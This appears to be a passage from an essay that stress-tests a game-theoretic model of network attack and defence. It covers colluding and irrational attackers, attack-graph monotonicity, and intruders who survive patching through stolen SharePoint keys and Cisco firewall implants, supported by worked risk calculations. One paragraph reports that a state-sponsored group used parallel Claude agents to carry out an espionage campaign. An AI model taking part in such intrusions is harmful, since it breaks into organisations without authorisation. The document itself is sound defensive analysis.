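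Merging the seller and buyer into one attacker suits these cases fairly well, since the buyer receives what the seller gained. But finding a buyer can take time, which may give the defender another chance to remove the intruder. In the running example, one extra chance before the buyer arrives lowers the probability of a successful attack from 0.116 to 0.15 × 0.116 = 0.017. The defender has to notice the broker first, though, and may get no extra chance if a buyer is already waiting.

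Ransomware affiliates are less like a single player. They carry out attacks with tools supplied by a central group. In a June 2023 advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners described LockBit's affiliates as largely unconnected, with widely varying methods. A model that treated them as one attacker would combine the skills of affiliates who may never have spoken to each other.

Unrelated groups can also end up in the same network. In March 2023, CISA reported that several groups had exploited the same flaw in a US federal agency's web server. Patching the flaw would close that route to all of them but wouldn't necessarily remove those already inside. This situation is closer to the case of separate footholds, where the probability of a successful attack was 0.22 or 0.80.

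Teams of AI agents may fit the merged attacker best, because they share aims and much of their knowledge. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Several instances of Claude worked on separate tasks, while the surrounding software tracked the attack and combined their results. Because such agents can work in parallel, a model that gives them one move per turn would understate the risk.

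These reports show that each arrangement occurs, but not how often. Assuming that attackers are independent can also be wrong. Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) notes that researchers usually study attackers on machine-learning systems separately, although attackers with different objectives may work together.

### Does the attacker want everything?

Khakpour and Parker's attacker wants as many capabilities as possible. Taken literally, this goal means it would prefer control of ten ordinary laptops to control of one payroll server. The goal fits some attackers better than others. *Game Theory with Learning for Cyber Security Monitoring* (Chung, 2015) contrasts common malware, which infects computers indiscriminately, with Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that targeted control systems at Iran's nuclear facilities. Stuxnet was extremely selective about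 its targets, although it used four zero-day flaws.

Attackers who want money also have reasons to hold back. Chung describes the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, in which intruders stayed in the network for more than a month and stole information about an estimated 110 million customers. Taking over every machine they could reach might have exposed them before they had stolen the data.

Yang and colleagues account for this concern by subtracting the risk of exposure from the attacker's benefit. Their attackers may cover their tracks and leave without reaching their goal. In the running example, an intruder that has survived the first removal attempt will succeed with probability 0.77 if it continues. Suppose it could instead leave unnoticed, while a failed attack would expose it. It should leave if its loss from exposure would be more than about 3.3 times its gain from the theft. A spy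 with years of other operations to protect might well leave, and the risk of theft from that spy would then be zero instead of 0.116.

The standard calculation still gives a valid upper limit for such an attacker if the query is about the outcome the company fears. For example, a guarantee that the database is safe doesn't cover an intruder who wants to read the chief executive's e-mail.

### Opponents who play badly

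Attackers may also fail to choose the best way of pursuing their aims. Chung illustrates the problem with an experiment in which people pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose 0. The winning number was 22, so a player who chose 0 would have lost.

Chung then simulated attacks based on incidents at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. An attacker logs in, downloads a file and tries to run it. The defender can recognise well-known malware, but rare or new malware looks like an ordinary download. A correct response sends the attacker back to the start.

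One defender followed the equilibrium strategy, which assumes that the attacker plays as well as possible. Another used "naive Q-learning", a simple method that ignores what the opponent is doing and keeps a score Q(s, a) for each response a in each state s. After each response, the score becomes

αQ(s, a) + (1 − α)R + γV(s′),

where R is the reward just received, V(s′) is the best expected score from the next state, α sets how much the old score counts, and γ is the discount factor. A third defender also learned from experience but still assumed that the attacker would choose the most damaging action.

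On average, the equilibrium defender did best, and its results varied little between opponents. Against an attacker who acted at random, however, the naive learner did better. It learned to respond to the attacks that caused the most damage, whereas the equilibrium defender kept guarding against clever choices that this attacker rarely made. The naive learner also did better than the third defender, despite having less information. Choosing at random is an extreme form of bad play, though, and real attackers who make mistakes probably fall between the random attacker and the perfect one.

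The naive learner had an advantage, but it was also predictable. Against an equilibrium attacker, it settled on a single response in each state, while the equilibrium defender mixed two responses in the proportions 0.4 and 0.6. An attacker who can also learn may exploit this predictability. Suppose a defender has two servers and can inspect one each night. Choosing by coin toss stops half the attacks. If the intruder picks the first server 90% of the time, a defender who learns this and always inspects that server will stop 90% of the attacks, until the intruder notices and switches to the other server.

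## Does an attacker keep what it has gained until the defender takes it away?

Khakpour and Parker assume that an attacker, whatever its goals or skill, keeps each capability until the defender revokes it. This means that attackers never lose access by accident, for example when somebody restarts a server, and that a successful defence always removes the access. The model overstates the risk if such accidents do happen, which is the safer error, but understates it if a defence only seems to work. Official advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe cases of the second kind, in which intruders remained after systems were patched.

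### Why attack graphs only grow

Researchers who study attack graphs call the claim about accidents "monotonicity". Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik based an influential algorithm on it in 2002. Lippmann and Ingols (2005) explain in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* that no attack step in the 2002 model ever "eliminates a precondition for another attack".

This saves a lot of computation. Suppose an attacker can gain ten capabilities in any order. It could hold any of 1,024 combinations along the way, and could gain all ten in about 3.6 million different orders. But if gaining one capability never rules out another, the order doesn't affect what the attacker can eventually reach. An algorithm can add every capability that is available now, then every capability that those make available, and so on, finishing within ten rounds without going back to try a different order.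 *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, describes a later method that builds its graph in layers like this and needs no backtracking for the same reason.

The graph also has no loops, and its size grows only polynomially with the number of vulnerabilities and connected pairs of machines, according to *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015). Lippmann and Ingols knew of no research algorithm with a better limit on its running time when the 2002 paper came out, although the paper's algorithm could handle at most a few hundred machines. They contrast it with a method from the same year that explored every possible state of the network and took five seconds for four machines, but hours for five machines with a few more flaws.

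The drawback is that the graph can't represent a step that takes something away. Suppose an attacker breaks into a server in a way that crashes its e-mail service. The attacker can no longer use that service, but the graph still shows it as a way in. Lippmann and Ingols mention changed passwords and newly patched flaws as other events that such a graph may not reflect. *Exact Inference Techniques* describes monotonicity as "not always applicable" but reasonable in most cases.

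Khakpour and Parker's game is only partly monotonic, because the defender can take away capabilities that the attacker would otherwise keep. The game therefore has to track which combination of capabilities the attacker holds at each moment, and it loses much of the reduction in states that full monotonicity would give. This is why a graph with 50 nodes became a game with 17,600 states.

Once the game tracks combinations, accidental losses would be easy to add. In Khakpour and Parker's notation, each possible outcome of an action can change any of the player's variables. A failed attack step could therefore set the attacker's access variable to false instead of leaving it unchanged. The analyst would need to estimate how often this happens, but wouldn't need any new variables.

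### How intruders lose access

A program that exists only in a server's memory disappears when the server restarts. A stolen login session stops working when it expires. An employee who changes a password for an unrelated reason locks out anyone who was using the old one. Rival intruders can also remove each other's access, which halved the thief's chances in an earlier version of the running example.

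Some exploits crash the program they attack. Many exploits depend on knowing where a program keeps things in memory, and Isosceles' *An Introduction to Exploit Reliability* describes defences that make those locations harder to predict. Android's default memory allocator randomises the location of each chunk of memory. Another defence, GWP-ASan, handles a small share of memory requests differently to catch bugs, so an exploit that usually works will occasionally fail. If the program crashes as a result, the attacker may lose its access.

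If the attacker in the running example loses its access whenever the final step fails, it succeeds with probability 0.15 × 0.74 = 0.111 instead of 0.116. The difference is small because the defender would probably have removed the attacker on its next turn anyway.

Accidental loss of access matters more when the defender notices fewer of the attacker's moves. If the defender notices only half of them, losing access after a failed attempt lowers the attacker's probability of success from 0.50 to 0.43. If the defender notices none, the probability falls from 1 to 0.74. If the loss comes earlier, so that half of the attackers who survive a removal attempt lose access before they can try the final step, the original probability of 0.116 falls to 0.057.

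Competent intruders work hard to avoid losing access. In an attack on a US federal agency, intruders controlled a Cisco firewall with one malicious program and then added another, FIRESTARTER, to keep their access, according to a government advisory carried by Fixed Intel. This suggests that they didn't expect access to last by itself, so the assumption that attackers keep their gains until the defender removes them fits careful intruders better than careless ones.

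### A patched server with an intruder in it

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In July 2025, attackers combined two of its flaws to break into servers that organisations ran themselves. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the attackers could read everything on a server and run programs on it, and that some of them encrypted files for ransom. CISA (2025) later analysed six malicious files. Three were web shells, pages on a server that carry out an intruder's commands, and another stole the server's cryptographic keys.

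A SharePoint server uses these "machine keys" to check that certain data in a web request is genuine. ComplexDiscovery's *SharePoint attackers are stealing the keys* explains that an intruder with a copy of the keys can forge requests that the server accepts, and so get back in even after the server is fully patched. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore calls it "critical" to replace the keys and restart the web server software after patching. CSA Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment* (2025) warned that attackers could still exploit servers that had only been patched.

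In Khakpour and Parker's game, a patch can't remove the flaw but leave the attacker with root access, because a successful patch sets the variables for both to false at the same time.

The rule that patching removes an intruder is reasonable in some cases. Installing a patch often involves a restart, which removes an intruder whose code exists only in memory. So the rule works if the defender patches before the intruder has set up another way in, but many companies take a long time to notice an intruder, which makes this less likely.

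The patch may not remove the flaw either. Microsoft acknowledged that its regular July update had only partly fixed the SharePoint flaws and issued further updates that month. A company that installed the first update promptly could have believed that both variables were false when both were still true.

Removing an intruder properly takes several steps in the right order. In 2025, CISA advised organisations to replace the keys, install the patch, replace the keys again and restart the web server. The restart makes the server load the new keys, but it also reloads any malicious modules still listed in its configuration files. CSA Singapore also advises removing web shells, scheduled tasks and newly created user accounts.

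The game treats all this as one action that works with probability 0.85. If a clean-up has five independent parts that must all work, each must work about 97% of the time for the whole clean-up to work 85% of the time. The parts can also fail without anyone noticing, whereas in the running example the defender always learns whether removal has worked.

Some footholds are outside the company's machines. Rebuilding a server from scratch, which CSA Singapore strongly recommends, removes the web shells and hidden accounts on it, but not the attacker's copy of a key, which will keep working if the rebuilt server uses the same key. The Singapore guide therefore tells organisations to replace the keys even after a rebuild.

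A year later, attackers were again stealing SharePoint keys, using new flaws. In an alert dated 14 July 2026, CISA (2026) told organisations to search for key-stealing programs before replacing the keys, because a program left on the server could steal the new ones. CSA Singapore's guide had listed the steps in the opposite order, with malicious files deleted after the keys were changed. Changing the keys first is safer on a rebuilt server than on one that has only been patched.

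Intruders on Cisco firewalls could keep their access after the device was patched. Cisco published fixed software in September 2025, but in April 2026 Cisco (2026) reported that attackers could stay on a device through the upgrade by hiding in the underlying operating system. National Law Review's *CISA Warning* (2026) adds that FIRESTARTER affects devices that attackers had broken into before September 2025, and that it survives ordinary restarts as well as updates. On such a device, the patch closed the flaws but did not remove the intruder, who may have stayed for seven months.

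CISA found the infection at the federal agency because its monitoring picked up suspicious connections. It then ordered agencies to submit copies of their devices' memory for checking, and SecurityWeek (2026) reports that they also had to hard-reset the devices by 30 April. The defender can learn which state the game is in by checking the memory, but the reset is useful even if the defender doesn't know the state.

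These devices were firewalls, and an attacker who controls a firewall may be able to open network routes that were closed when the company ran its scan. Lippmann and Ingols pointed out in 2005 that the monotonic algorithm couldn't represent this, because it fixes the list of open routes before it builds the graph.

### How often do intruders come back?

SharePoint guidance from CISA, Microsoft and CSA Singapore explains how intruders can return after a clean-up but gives no figure for how often they do. Figures for the scale of an attack are easier to find. The Stack's *FIRESTARTER backdoor used for persistence on Cisco boxes in widespread campaign* reports that one group hacked more than 20,000 Fortinet devices in 2022 and 2023, in a campaign whose malware also survived restarts and upgrades. That figure includes all the hacked devices, whether or not the intruder outlasted a clean-up.

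The rate would be hard to measure even with good records. A company that misses a leftover foothold will count the clean-up as a success. If it finds the same intruder six months later, it may record a new intrusion. A company could get a rough estimate by examining a random sample of its cleaned machines in much more detail than usual, but this would miss stolen keys and passwords, since the attacker keeps the copies elsewhere.

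Without such an estimate, the running example can at least show how much depends on it. Suppose a fraction h of apparently successful removals leave a hidden foothold. The defender believes the intruder has gone and stands down, so the attacker can keep trying until the final step works. If w is the probability that the attack succeeds, then

w = 0.85h + 0.15 × (0.74 + 0.26w)
w = (0.85h + 0.111) / 0.961.

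| Apparent removals that leave a foothold (h) | Attack succeeds (w) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.116 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.56 |

If one removal in five leaves the attacker a foothold, the risk is two and a half times the standard figure. Making the attacker lose access after every failed attempt lowered the risk by only about 0.005. A leftover foothold in one removal out of 200 would cancel that reduction.

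The equation assumes that a hidden attacker always succeeds eventually, which may be too pessimistic. But even if the attacker gets only one attempt from the hidden foothold, perhaps because a failure would crash the server, the probability is still 0.25.

The assumption can also lead a company to choose the wrong defence. Suppose that patching and rebuilding each appear to work 85% of the time, but one in five apparently successful patches leaves a foothold and a rebuild never does. The standard model treats the two as equally effective, so a company using it would choose whichever is cheaper. But rebuilding instead of patching lowers the probability of a theft from 0.29 to 0.116. If a theft costs 1,000, the company should be willing to pay up to about 170 more for each rebuild than for each patch. This could matter for a business like the tax system in Khakpour and Parker's case study,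 where taking a service down is very expensive and patching apparently isn't.

### Adding the foothold to the game

A modeller can reply that none of this is a problem with the game itself. Khakpour and Parker's definitions allow the analyst to give each foothold its own variable, such as *attacker has a copy of the machine key*, and its own revocation, such as *replace the key*. Patching would then set only the flaw's variable to false, and the attacker would keep its root access until the defender took some other action.

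However, the attack graph may not include these extra capabilities. An attacker needs control of the server to steal its key, and the key is useful mainly for regaining that control. In a monotonic graph, an attacker never loses control once they have it, so there is no reason to include a route for regaining it. The analyst may have to add such routes by hand.

Each new variable can double the number of states. Tracking a stolen key and a hidden account for each of the four vulnerable machines in Khakpour and Parker's case study would add eight variables. That could multiply the smallest game's 17,600 states by 256, to about 4.5 million. PRISM-games took around two minutes on the games with about 1.4 million states. The real increase would probably be smaller, since many combinations can't occur. But the analyst would also need probabilities for creating and removing each foothold, which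 the public advisories don't provide.

Even a game with all the right variables will understate the risk if the defender can see them. Suppose again that one apparent removal in five leaves the attacker with a stolen key. The attacker uses it to get back in, which takes one move. With full observation, the defender sees the attacker return and gets another turn, so the round starts again from the beginning:

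w = 0.85 × 0.2 × w + 0.15 × (0.74 + 0.26w),

which gives w = 0.14. A defender who has stood down and doesn't notice the return faces 0.29. If it notices half the time, the probability is 0.22. An analyst who added the stolen key to a fully observed game would therefore find that it raised the risk only from 0.116 to 0.14, and might conclude that replacing keys wasn't worth the trouble.

Making the foothold invisible to the defender fixes this, but Khakpour and Parker's theorems then no longer apply, because they require the defender to see any capability that triggers a defence. The defender has to act on a belief about whether a foothold remains. In this example, it should assign that a probability of 0.2 after a removal that appears to have succeeded.

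Suppose a second clean-up costs 50 and would remove 80% of any remaining footholds, and that any foothold left in place eventually leads to a theft costing 1,000. The second clean-up then saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 160 on average, so the defender should do it straight away. Now suppose the defender waits a day and sees no alerts. The monitoring system described earlier raises an alert on 80% of days with an intruder and 5% of days without one, so a quiet day lowers the defender's belief that a foothold remains from 0.2 to 0.05. A second clean-up would then save only 40 on average, less than it costs.

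But this reasoning holds only if the intruder is easy to detect. If the intruder works slowly and sets off an alert on just 10% of days, a quiet day lowers the defender's belief that it is present only from 0.20 to 0.19. The second clean-up is then still worth about three times what it costs.
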